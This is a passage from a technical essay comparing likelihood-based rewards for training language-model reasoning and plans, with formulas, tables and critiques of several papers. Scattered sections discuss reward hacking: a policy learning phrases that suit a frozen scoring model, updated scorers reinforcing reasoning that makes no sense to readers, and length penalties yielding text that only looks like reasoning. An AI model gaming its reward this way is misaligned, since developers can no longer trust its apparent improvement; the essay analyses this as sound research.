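$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log q(y \mid x,z)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log q(y \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right]$$

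Tang and colleagues make this point about VR-CLI and conclude that it only partly optimises the likelihood of the reference text. The criticism is fair if the model that writes the final text can be trained. In Gurung and Lapata's system, that model is frozen by design, so the reinforcing term is the whole gradient of the corresponding bound for the pair of models.

Tang and colleagues found that the fitting term worked best with a weight from 0 to 0.01 for short answers, but needed a weight of about 1 for longer answers and proofs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, object to a fixed weight because it trains the model to give the reference answer after any trace, including a wrong one. In their example, a trace ends by counting seven apples when the correct answer is six. The fitting term would train the model to say "6" anyway, which teaches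 it to ignore its own reasoning. Their method, VeriFree, weights the term by the probability of the reference answer after the trace, so a trace that makes that answer unlikely contributes little.

They offer this only as a hypothesis about why VeriFree did better on short answers. The hypothesis is harder to apply to a chapter, because a chapter's probability is practically zero whatever plan comes before it. A large fitting term is also risky on long answers, where Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw traces shrink until training was little more than supervised fine-tuning.

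### Frozen, updated and self-scoring models

The scoring model can be a frozen copy of the starting model, a copy that developers update at intervals, or the policy itself.

| Scoring model | Cost | Stability of the reward | What the policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | A second model in memory, unless the KL penalty already needs one | The same trace always earns the same reward | Fixed quirks of one model |
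| Copy updated at intervals | A second model or a small adapter | Changes at each update | Quirks that later pass into the scoring model |
| The policy itself | No second model, but the fitting term needs a backward pass through the reference text | Changes at every training step | Traces that only this model finds useful |

*NOVER* (2025) argues against freezing the scoring model. Its policy writes both the reasoning and the answer, and a copy of the policy scores the reasoning by the perplexity of the reference answer. If that copy is frozen, it becomes a poorer guide to which reasoning will help the policy as the policy changes. Gurung and Lapata largely avoid this problem because the frozen model that scores the reasoning also writes the chapters. The best model for scoring is therefore probably the one that will use the reasoning.

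Because a frozen model never changes, the policy also has the whole training run to find phrases that happen to lower the model's perplexity. The plan full of sentences about how "the chapter ends" may be an example. Scoring the same plan with an unrelated model would help show whether it contained useful information or merely suited that copy of Qwen.

The scoring model in *NOVER* moves a tenth of the way towards the policy every 100 steps. Over the longest permitted run, 5,000 steps, the starting weights' share would fall to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The overhead is small. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 0.4% of the model, so the policy and the scoring model can share all their other weights. Computing the rewards takes about 5% of training time. In the paper's tests, training was more stable when the scoring model was updated than when it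 was frozen.

Updating also means the policy gradually shapes its own scoring model. The paper defends this by arguing that the scoring model does not judge anything, because the reference answer is an objective standard. But only the reference text is fixed, and its probability after a given trace still depends on the model. If the policy develops an odd style of reasoning, an updated scoring model may learn to use it, and the reward will then reinforce the style even if it makes no sense to a reader.

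When the policy scores itself, the scorer changes with the policy at every step. This design uses the least memory. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty, so they need no second model. When they replace the model's answer with the reference answer, the last character before the answer can merge with different neighbours during tokenisation, giving the policy a token sequence it would never have produced. They avoid this by ending the trace one character early, inside the tag that opens the answer.

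Self-scoring makes the reward harder to interpret. As the fitting term trains the policy to predict the reference texts, their log-probability can rise after every trace, even an empty one. Comparing traces within a group removes any rise they all share, so it need not distort the update. But the average reward still increases, and a developer could mistake this for better reasoning. Scoring new texts with and without a trace, using the same version of the model, can separate the two effects.

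### When the baseline cancels

VR-CLI already makes a comparison of this kind, since its improvement formula divides by the perplexity without a plan. With GRPO, however, this baseline can drop out of the update entirely. Let $B$ be the baseline perplexity and $P_i$ the perplexity with plan $i$. The improvement is

$$I_i = 100 - \frac{100}{B}\,P_i$$

For a given chapter, $B$ is the same for every plan, so the improvement is an affine function of $P_i$: a constant plus a fixed multiple of it. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant 100, and then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor $100/B$. Only the minus sign survives:

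$$A_i = \frac{I_i - \mathrm{mean}(I)}{\mathrm{std}(I)} = -\,\frac{P_i - \mathrm{mean}(P)}{\mathrm{std}(P)}$$

An appendix to *NOVER* proves this, and the method leaves out the baseline as redundant. In the earlier worked example, the four plans had perplexities of 19.7, 19.5, 19.995 and 19.9, with a mean of 19.774 and a standard deviation of 0.191. Without using the baseline of 20.0, the formula gives advantages of 0.39, 1.44, −1.16 and −0.66, the same as those computed from the raw improvements.

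Because of this cancellation, GRPO assigns a positive advantage to the least harmful plan in a group even if every plan makes the chapter harder to predict. *NOVER* replaces perplexities with ranks to stabilise training, but it has the same property because some trace always ranks first, even if the model would have done better with no reasoning.

Fixed thresholds bring the baseline back, because the steps in VR-CLI's reward are not an affine function of perplexity. Keep the same four plans and change only the baseline:

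| Baseline perplexity | Rewards for plans A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 20.0 | 0.9, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.76, 1.02, −1.52, −0.25 |
| 21.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With a baseline of 19.4, all four plans would be harmful and earn zero. The policy would learn nothing from the group, which is better than learning to prefer the least harmful plan. Gurung and Lapata mention an alternative, replacing negative improvements with zero, which would also prevent the policy from learning that preference.

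The baseline also matters for the contrastive reward from the follow-up work, which subtracts half the improvement on an unrelated chapter. Each chapter has its own baseline, and the two together determine how much weight each perplexity gets. The baseline matters again in some algorithms that subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The factor $100/B$ then remains, so the same absolute fall in perplexity counts for less on a chapter that was harder to predict to begin with.

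### From hidden variables to pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested their approach on small problems, including filling in a missing sentence in five-sentence stories. Gurung and Lapata call this work the closest to their own and adopt its hidden-variable framing. Between the two papers, other researchers applied likelihood scores to reasoning more broadly. Quiet-STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to write short rationales that help it predict the text that follows.

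*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called LaTRO, which is close to JEPO. As Zhou and colleagues write it, the reward is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z) - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

and the fitting term has a weight of 1. The subtracted part charges a trace for being more probable under the policy than under the starting model. This corresponds to a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, so in the idealised case LaTRO also aims at the posterior.

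Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked which reward would suit a model that learns to reason from ordinary text instead of questions with known answers. They proposed Reasoning Advantage, which *NOVER* describes as a relative gain in perplexity, like VR-CLI's. This reward helped on free-form questions. For general text, they concluded that future work needed stronger training algorithms that explore more reasoning traces as the model learns.

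Two later methods brought reinforcement learning into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason before it predicts what comes next, and gives a reward only if the prediction matches the real text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this all-or-nothing reward with a gain in log-probability:

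$$r = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token in a document, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $z$ is a sampled thought. An example on NVIDIA's *RLP* project page uses a sentence about how plants, algae and bacteria make food. The sampled thought is that the process relies on energy from the sun, and the reward is the resulting rise in the log-probability of "sunlight".

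In RLP, the policy scores its own thoughts, but only the thought tokens receive a gradient, so self-scoring allows a fitting term but doesn't require one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one random token per document. RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9. These tests mostly have short answers, so the results are weak evidence about long prose.

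The baseline $\bar{p}_\phi$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. After each step, its weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current model's. By the paper's own formulas, the baseline cancels here too, because the advantages subtract the mean reward over all thoughts sampled for the same token, and those thoughts share one baseline value. The baseline affects the reward that developers see during training, but not the direction or size of the update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the lag helps to prevent reward hacking. They argue that a frozen baseline would fall too far behind, while one with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. But the lag cannot be what prevents reward hacking, since the baseline doesn't affect the update.

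## Combining many token probabilities into one reward

A scoring model assigns a probability to each token of a reference completion, but GRPO needs one reward per trace. VR-CLI and JEPO's single-sample bound both rely on summing the logarithms of these probabilities. Other methods combine the probabilities differently, and the choice of method can change which of two traces earns the higher reward.

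Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token of the reference completion, given the prompt, the trace and the reference tokens before it. For a reference of $T$ tokens, there are four simple options:

| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | VeriFree |
| Summed log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | JEPO's single-sample bound |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | VR-CLI, through perplexity |
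| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | RLPR |

For a given reference completion, the first three always rank traces in the same order, because the logarithm is increasing and $T$ is fixed. They differ only in the size of the gaps between traces. The average token probability can reverse the order.

### Whole-answer probability

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy would produce the reference answer exactly. Suppose this probability is 30% after a given reasoning trace. A program that checks one sampled answer would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree skips sampling the answer and gives a reward of 0.3 every time. The expected reward is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate is never noisier. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VeriFree reached 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test,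 compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model.

The two rewards are equivalent only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference answer is "8/5", a trace that leads to "1.6" receives almost no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checks, describes this as trading the false positives of verifier models for the false negatives of exact matching. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, the results improved only slightly.

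They also kept only training examples with answers shorter than seven tokens. On long text, the product vanishes. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of

$$0.5^{200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. Higher precision would not help VeriFree, because it subtracts the average reward of the other traces from each trace's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages would be about as small as the rewards, so the policy would barely change.

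GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would restore their scale given enough numerical precision. But nearly all the credit would then go to one trace, as it does with JEPO's multi-sample bound.

### Averaging logarithms or probabilities

Taking logarithms solves the problem of scale. The 200 tokens above have a summed log-probability of −138.6 and an average of −0.693. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the constant factor $1/T$, so the sum and the average give identical advantages. Without that division, the sum gives long references more influence. A plan that raises the average by 0.01 raises the sum by 1 nat on a 100-token answer and by 25 nats on a 2,500-token chapter.

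Logarithms are very sensitive to improbable tokens, however. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product is five times as large in the second case. Even the geometric mean, which is the reciprocal of perplexity, rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The average probability rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. Yu and colleagues regard such a small change in one token as the kind of thing a synonym can cause, so they use the average:

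$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \hat{r} = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

Here $r'$ is the same average computed without any reasoning in the context. Subtracting $r'$ alone would have no effect under GRPO, but the clipping has an effect because it gives zero reward to every trace that does worse than no reasoning.

A longer example shows how far apart the two averages can be. Suppose a reference completion has 100 tokens, and 98 of them each have the same probability after trace A as after trace B. One of the other two is stylistic, such as an unusual dash, and has probability $10^{-2}$ after trace A and $10^{-6}$ after trace B. The other carries meaning and has probability 0.3 after trace A and 0.6 after trace B.

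| Change from trace A to trace B | Style token | Meaningful token | Net change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −9.21 | +0.69 | −0.085 |
| Sum of probabilities | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.0029 |

Trace B scores worse than trace A on average log-probability, almost entirely because of the style token, but better on average probability, where the style token has little effect. If trace A left the perplexity unchanged, trace B would raise it by 8.9%, and VR-CLI would give trace B a reward of zero.

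Averaging probabilities can give too little weight to an important token. Suppose a trace works out who the thief is, and the probability of the name rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. This adds 0.01 to the sum of probabilities, half as much as a comma that goes from 0.90 to 0.92. On the log scale, the name adds 9.21 and the comma 0.02. Averaging log probabilities thus gives more weight to gains on improbable tokens, so which average is better depends on what those tokens are. In fiction, some are arbitrary choices of wording and others are surprises that a good plan should anticipate.

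On short answers, the evidence favours the average probability. Yu and colleagues had people mark sampled responses as right or wrong, then checked how well different rewards separated the two groups. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. *Checking the Checkers* reports about 0.90 for the average probability, but adds that probability rewards still score correct paraphrases too low. Yu and colleagues tested only 50 general prompts and 50 mathematical ones.

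Yu and colleagues also trained a model with the likelihood of the whole answer as the reward instead of the average probability. This lowered the score from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 on the Minerva mathematics test. The untrained model did better, with 41.4 and 37.6. VeriFree itself, which limits answer length, scored 47.6 and 49.0 when they ran it. So whole-answer probability can work, but it depends heavily on the answers being short.

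### A comparison on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these four rewards, JEPO's multi-sample version, ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and supervised fine-tuning. They used two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen 2.5. Two of the four datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers. The other two have long answers that a program cannot check. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof is a set of mathematical proofs.

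On the mathematics problems, they measured success in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, whereas sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. These are the results on MATH, with 32 traces per problem during training:

| Training reward | Llama: greedy success (%) | Llama: sampled success (%) | Llama: perplexity | Qwen: greedy success (%) | Qwen: sampled success (%) | Qwen: perplexity |
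|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Whole-answer probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Summed log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.64 |

With greedy decoding, models trained on the different rewards perform almost equally well. With sampling, the models trained on log-probabilities do much worse, although they have by far the best perplexity on the reference answers. The gap is wider on DeepScaleR, where the Llama model trained on summed log-probability solved 32.4% of problems with greedy decoding and 18.0% with sampling. The model trained on whole-answer probability solved 31.8% and 28.5%, respectively.

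Log-probability heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two models each answer with a single token. The confident model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 60% of questions and 0.0001 on the rest. The cautious model gives it 0.75 on the same 60% and 0.1 on the rest. Sampling yields a correct answer 59% of the time from the confident model and 49% from the cautious one, but the confident model has a perplexity of 40, against 3 for the cautious one. A reward based on probability therefore ranks the confident model higher, while one based on log-probability ranks the cautious model higher. Greedy decoding gives them the same score if neither model ever makes the right answer its first choice on the hard 40%.

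This hedging could matter for long text because people usually generate prose by sampling, and the small chance of an unsuitable token recurs thousands of times in a chapter. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more probable tokens, would remove some of the risk.

JEPO's multi-sample reward falls between the two kinds. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested it only with groups of four traces. Training with it gave a higher sampled success rate than training with summed log-probability in all four combinations of model and mathematics dataset, by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. They saw no strong difference with greedy decoding and concluded that the extra complexity was not worthwhile.

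For the long answers, there was no success rate to measure, so the comparison rests on the perplexity of held-out reference answers:

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Whole-answer probability | Average token probability | Summed log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
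| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the models learned nothing about proofs, as expected, because the product of many token probabilities is close to zero. On Alpaca, this reward improved one model and made the other worse. The log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, and average token probability did slightly worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. But log-probability did not beat fine-tuning on long answers, where the reasoning traces had shrunk to almost nothing.

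### Dilution and the R3 reward

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reached a different ranking in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*. Their method, DRO, targets the same kind of task, one with a long reference answer and no program to check the result. They argue that both plain averages fail on long text because most tokens in a reference answer have nothing to do with the reasoning.

One example comes from ParaRev, a dataset in which a model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. One reasoning trace worked out that a section of the paper had moved and planned the revision accordingly, while another gave up. The plain log-probability reward was higher for the trace that gave up, largely because the better trace made the token "2" less likely. The reasoning appreciably changed the probability of only three tokens in the reference paragraph, and two of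 them, "existing" and a full stop, would have been hard to identify as important in advance.

From inspecting examples by hand, Xu and colleagues estimate that about 2–3% of the tokens in a typical reference answer respond to reasoning, and often less than 1% in legal contracts. To see what averaging does to so small a share, suppose that one token has a probability $\delta$ higher after a good trace than after a bad one. The other tokens vary at random from trace to trace with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. In an average over $t$ tokens, the useful difference shrinks to $\delta/t$. If the random variations are independent, they partly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}$. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so what matters is the ratio:

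$$\frac{\delta/t}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{t}}$$

The signal therefore decays as $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the variations are positively correlated, with a correlation of $\rho$, averaging cannot remove them. Their standard deviation levels off near $\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}$, and the signal decays as $1/t$. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.02$, the ratio comes out as follows:

| Reference length (tokens) | Independent noise | Correlated noise, $\rho = 0.1$ |
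|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.019 |

At the length of a typical chapter, the one informative token is practically invisible if the noise is correlated.

The calculation assumes that the number of informative tokens stays fixed as the text grows. If 2% of tokens were informative at every length, and all of them moved in the same direction, the signal would not fade, and with independent noise it would grow as $\sqrt{t}$. A chapter probably falls somewhere between these cases. A plan that names the thief makes the first mention of the name easier to predict, but after that the scoring model can predict the name from the chapter itself. Xu and colleagues similarly note that earlier informative tokens influence the probabilities of later ones, so the raw percentage of informative tokens overstates the amount of independent evidence.

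Their remedy is the Reasoning Reflection Reward, or R3, which gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies across the traces in a group. For trace $i$, the reward is

$$r_i^{\mathrm{R3}} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(p_{ij},\, \lambda_{\mathrm{low}},\, \lambda_{\mathrm{high}}\big)$$

$p_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after trace $i$, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that token's probability across the group. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the standard deviations into positive weights that add up to 1. A larger $\omega$ makes the weights more uneven, and Xu and colleagues use values from 1 to 2. Clipping raises probabilities below about 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers those above about 0.85 to 0.85, so changes within those ranges don't count.

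In the 100-token example above, the style token is below 0.05 after both traces, so it drops out of the comparison. With $\omega = 2$, the meaningful token gets a weight of 0.0135 instead of 0.01, and the gap between the traces grows from about 0.003 to 0.004. The weighting is gentler than the description suggests. A probability's standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so if the method computes $\sigma_j$ from probabilities, as the formula implies, the most responsive token possible gets $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of one that never changes. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from clipping, which removes the many tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible whatever the trace.

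Clipping also has a drawback for fiction. If the thief's name had probability $10^{-6}$ after one trace and $10^{-2}$ after another, clipping would raise both to 0.05, so R3 would not reward the discovery.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with each reward on ParaRev and on RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions. The reference answers average 258 and 116 tokens. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, reading every pair in both orders. For the medical questions, it judged by a rubric. These are the win rates before the researchers added their separate rubric checks on final answers:

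| Reward | ParaRev win rate (%) | RaR-Medicine win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Average token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Rubric scores | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 |

The paper labels the average log-probability reward "VeriFree", but VeriFree's own reward is the whole-answer probability, so the result says little about that method.

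On ParaRev, training on average log-probability produced no improvement that the judge could detect. The test set has about 2,400 paragraphs, so chance could move a win rate by a percentage point or so. R3's lead over average probability on ParaRev is larger than that margin, but its lead on the medical questions is less certain. On three of the four datasets in the study, R3 also reached similar results in a third to a half as many training steps as average probability.

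The fourth dataset, FinQA, fits the dilution argument well. Its answers are numbers that average six tokens, nearly all of them informative, and the three likelihood rewards produced similar accuracies, from 66.4% to 67.1%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Log-probability came out best overall in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' study. In Xu and colleagues' study, it beat the untrained model on legal contracts and financial questions, but not on paragraph revision or medical questions. Much of this conflict comes from what each study measured. On long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the perplexity of the reference text, which is very nearly what a log-probability reward optimises. For the revisions and medical answers, Xu and colleagues measured whether a judge preferred the text that the trained model wrote. A model can get much better at predicting an expert's paragraph without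 writing better paragraphs of its own. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, tied for the best perplexity in the first study, but in the second it made the model's revisions on ParaRev worse than the untrained model's.

The training also differed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues included the fitting term, which trains the model directly on the reference text, while in DRO only the trace could change the reward. A model in the first study could therefore lower its perplexity without reasoning any better. The models trained with the successful rewards did this, with traces of around ten tokens on the long answers. Because those traces contained hardly any reasoning, the near-tie between these rewards on proofs is little evidence about which reward is best at identifying good reasoning.

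DRO's comparison is the more relevant of the two for rewarding plans, because it isolates the effect of the reward on the trace and then evaluates the model's own writing. However, its references are about a tenth as long as a chapter, and its tasks leave much less room for choice than a story does. Its result is a reason to doubt rewards based on perplexity, including VR-CLI's, but it doesn't show that R3 would work better on fiction.

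### Weighting tokens by difficulty

A later method gives extra weight to tokens that the model finds hard to predict without reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, argue that plain averages of probability depend mostly on easy tokens, so an empty or trivial trace can still score well. They use a weighted sum of the token probabilities,

$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t$$

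with weights proportional to either $1/p_t^0$ or $-\log p_t^0$, where $p_t^0$ is the probability of the token after an empty trace. They then subtract the score of the empty trace and replace negative results with zero, much as RLPR does.

In the 100-token example, suppose an empty trace gives the same probabilities as trace A. If we weight by $1/p_t^0$, the style token's fall subtracts 1.00 from the reward and the meaningful token's rise adds 1.00, so the changes almost cancel. If we weight by $-\log p_t^0$, the fall subtracts 0.05 and the rise adds 0.36. Weighting by $1/p_t^0$ can also give rare tokens very large rewards. A rise from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds 9, whether the token is the thief's name or a typo.

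R3 and difficulty weighting would treat many tokens in a novel differently. A minor character's surname, for example, is very hard to predict at its first mention, and planning does not help. Difficulty weighting gives it a large weight, while R3 gives it a small one because its probability hardly changes between traces. The large weight does little harm as long as the probability stays near zero, but if the weight is $1/p_t^0$, even tiny random changes in the probability can affect the reward.

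Wang and colleagues trained three models on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks. Here are the results for the two Llama models:

| Training method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| Summed log-probability | 34.1 | 49.0 |
| Whole-answer probability | 35.2 | 48.1 |
| Average token probability | 35.7 | 50.8 |
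| Geometric mean of probabilities | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Weighted sum, $1/p_t^0$ | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted sum, $-\log p_t^0$ | 39.9 | 56.2 |

On the smaller model, the three earlier rewards all did worse than fine-tuning. The third model, Mistral 7B, did best with the geometric mean, at 47.0, so it is not settled whether difficulty weighting is better than simpler alternatives. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the earlier methods, and these may not perform as well as the originals.

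The geometric mean and summed log-probability put traces in the same order, but they give the reference tokens different weights in the fitting term. Each token has a weight of 1 with summed log-probability, whereas with the geometric mean its weight is the geometric mean divided by $T$, which is at most 0.01 for a 100-token answer. Part of the 5.9-point difference between the two on the larger model may therefore come from training less directly on the reference text rather than from judging the traces better. The same caution applies to the other rows in the table.

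### Dividing the credit within a trace

Each of these rewards is a single number for the whole trace, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) keeps the summed log-probability of the reference answer as the reward but varies the credit from token to token. It compares each token's probability under the policy, with the correct answer added to the prompt, to its probability under the frozen starting model, without the answer. Tokens that score relatively high in this comparison get a little more credit than the rest.

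After normalising and clipping these differences, they compute the advantage of reasoning token $t$ as

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A} + \lambda\,|\hat{A}|\,w_t$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the whole trace and $w_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.1. A trace with an advantage of 1 thus gives its tokens advantages between 0.9 and 1.1, and no token in a good trace can receive a negative one.

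On four general-knowledge benchmarks, token-level credit helped only when the limits were applied. The plain log-probability reward averaged 36.4%. Adding token-level credit lowered the average to 34.3% without the limits and raised it to 37.0% with them. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the full method raised the average from 31.5% to 34.0%. More than half of that gain comes from one competition set of 40 problems, on which the model solved 12 instead of 8.

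All these benchmarks have short answers that a program can match exactly. To apply the method to a novel, we would have to put the published chapter in the second prompt, and the tokens whose probability rose most might just be those that echo the chapter's wording.

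## When the reasoning shrinks to nothing or grows without limit

In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with long answers, the reasoning traces nearly disappeared during training. When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the summed log-probability of reference proofs, its average trace fell from 474 tokens to about 9. Perplexity on held-out proofs improved from 3.62 to 3.04, but supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning also reached 3.04.

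This failure is called reasoning collapse. It defeats the purpose of a method meant to teach planning, because reinforcement learning takes much more compute than fine-tuning and here gave the same result. In the opposite failure, traces grow until they fill the available space with garbled text.

### Collapse on long answers

The collapse affected both models and both datasets of long answers. These are the average trace lengths in tokens after training with different rewards:

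| Model and dataset | Untrained | Whole-answer probability | Average token probability | Summed log-probability | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 470 | 9 | 9 | 34 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 225 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 59 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

The counts include formatting tokens, so a fine-tuned model with no trace still has a count of 5, and a count of 9 leaves room for only a few words. The whole-answer probability reward preserved the traces on proofs only because it was practically zero and the models learned nothing from it.

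After the collapse, which trace the Llama model wrote made no difference to the likelihood of a proof. The average log-probability was −1.1124 whether that likelihood was computed from one sampled trace or averaged over 32.

On mathematics problems with short answers, the traces also shrank at first under the log-probability rewards, then lengthened again. With summed log-probability on MATH, Llama's traces ended at 299 tokens, compared with 327 before training, and Qwen's grew from 222 to 381. The reasoning was useful on these problems, as Llama's perplexity on the reference answers was 2.21, compared with 2.63 for supervised fine-tuning. The traces did not shrink at first in models trained with whole-answer probability or a right-or-wrong reward.

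The mathematics and long-answer experiments differed in more than answer length. The main mathematics runs used 32 traces per problem and a small KL penalty, while the long-answer runs used four traces and no penalty. The number of traces does not explain the different results, because the traces also recovered on mathematics with four per problem. The lack of a KL penalty might have contributed, and the researchers later tested adding one as a remedy.

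### Why short traces win at first

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that longer traces initially made the reference answer less likely. They took 100 problems from each dataset, sampled 1,000 traces per problem from the untrained Llama model, and measured the correlation between trace length and the log-probability of the answer.

The correlation on proofs depended on how they calculated it. When they pooled all the traces, it was close to zero and slightly positive. When they calculated it separately for each problem and averaged the results, it was clearly negative. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

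| Problem | Trace length (tokens) | Average log-probability of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −1.40 |
| 1 | 300 | −1.45 |
| 2 | 500 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 600 | −1.05 |

Across all four traces, length correlates positively with the likelihood of the proof, because problem 2 has both longer traces and a more predictable proof. Within each problem, however, the shorter trace gives the proof a higher likelihood. GRPO and similar algorithms compare traces only with others for the same problem, so they reinforce the shorter trace for both problems.

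The same measurement fits the results on mathematics. The correlation within problems was negative with log-probability on MATH, and the traces shrank at first. It was slightly positive with whole-answer probability, and the traces did not shrink.

The researchers also found that the untrained model predicted a reference answer better from the question alone than from the question followed by its own reasoning trace. Plans from Gurung and Lapata's untrained model had a milder effect of the same kind, worsening perplexity by 0.06% on average. A policy whose traces initially hurt prediction can improve its reward right away by writing less, while learning to write useful traces takes longer.

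### Attempts to keep the reasoning

The researchers tried to stop the collapse in three ways. They added a KL penalty and, separately, a penalty for short traces:

$$R_l(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\ 0)$$

Here $|z|$ is the length of the trace, $l_0$ is a threshold between 100 and 500 tokens, and $r$ is the penalty for each token the trace falls short of it, chosen to roughly cancel the reward the policy had gained by shortening its traces during the first 40 steps of the original run. For example, if the reward had risen by 40 while the traces lost 400 tokens, $r$ would be 0.1. With a threshold of 100, a 10-token trace would lose 9 points, and a trace of 100 tokens or more would lose nothing.

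Both penalties preserved text that looked like reasoning, but that text didn't help the model predict the reference answers. A stronger KL penalty or a higher length threshold kept the traces longer and made the answers less likely.

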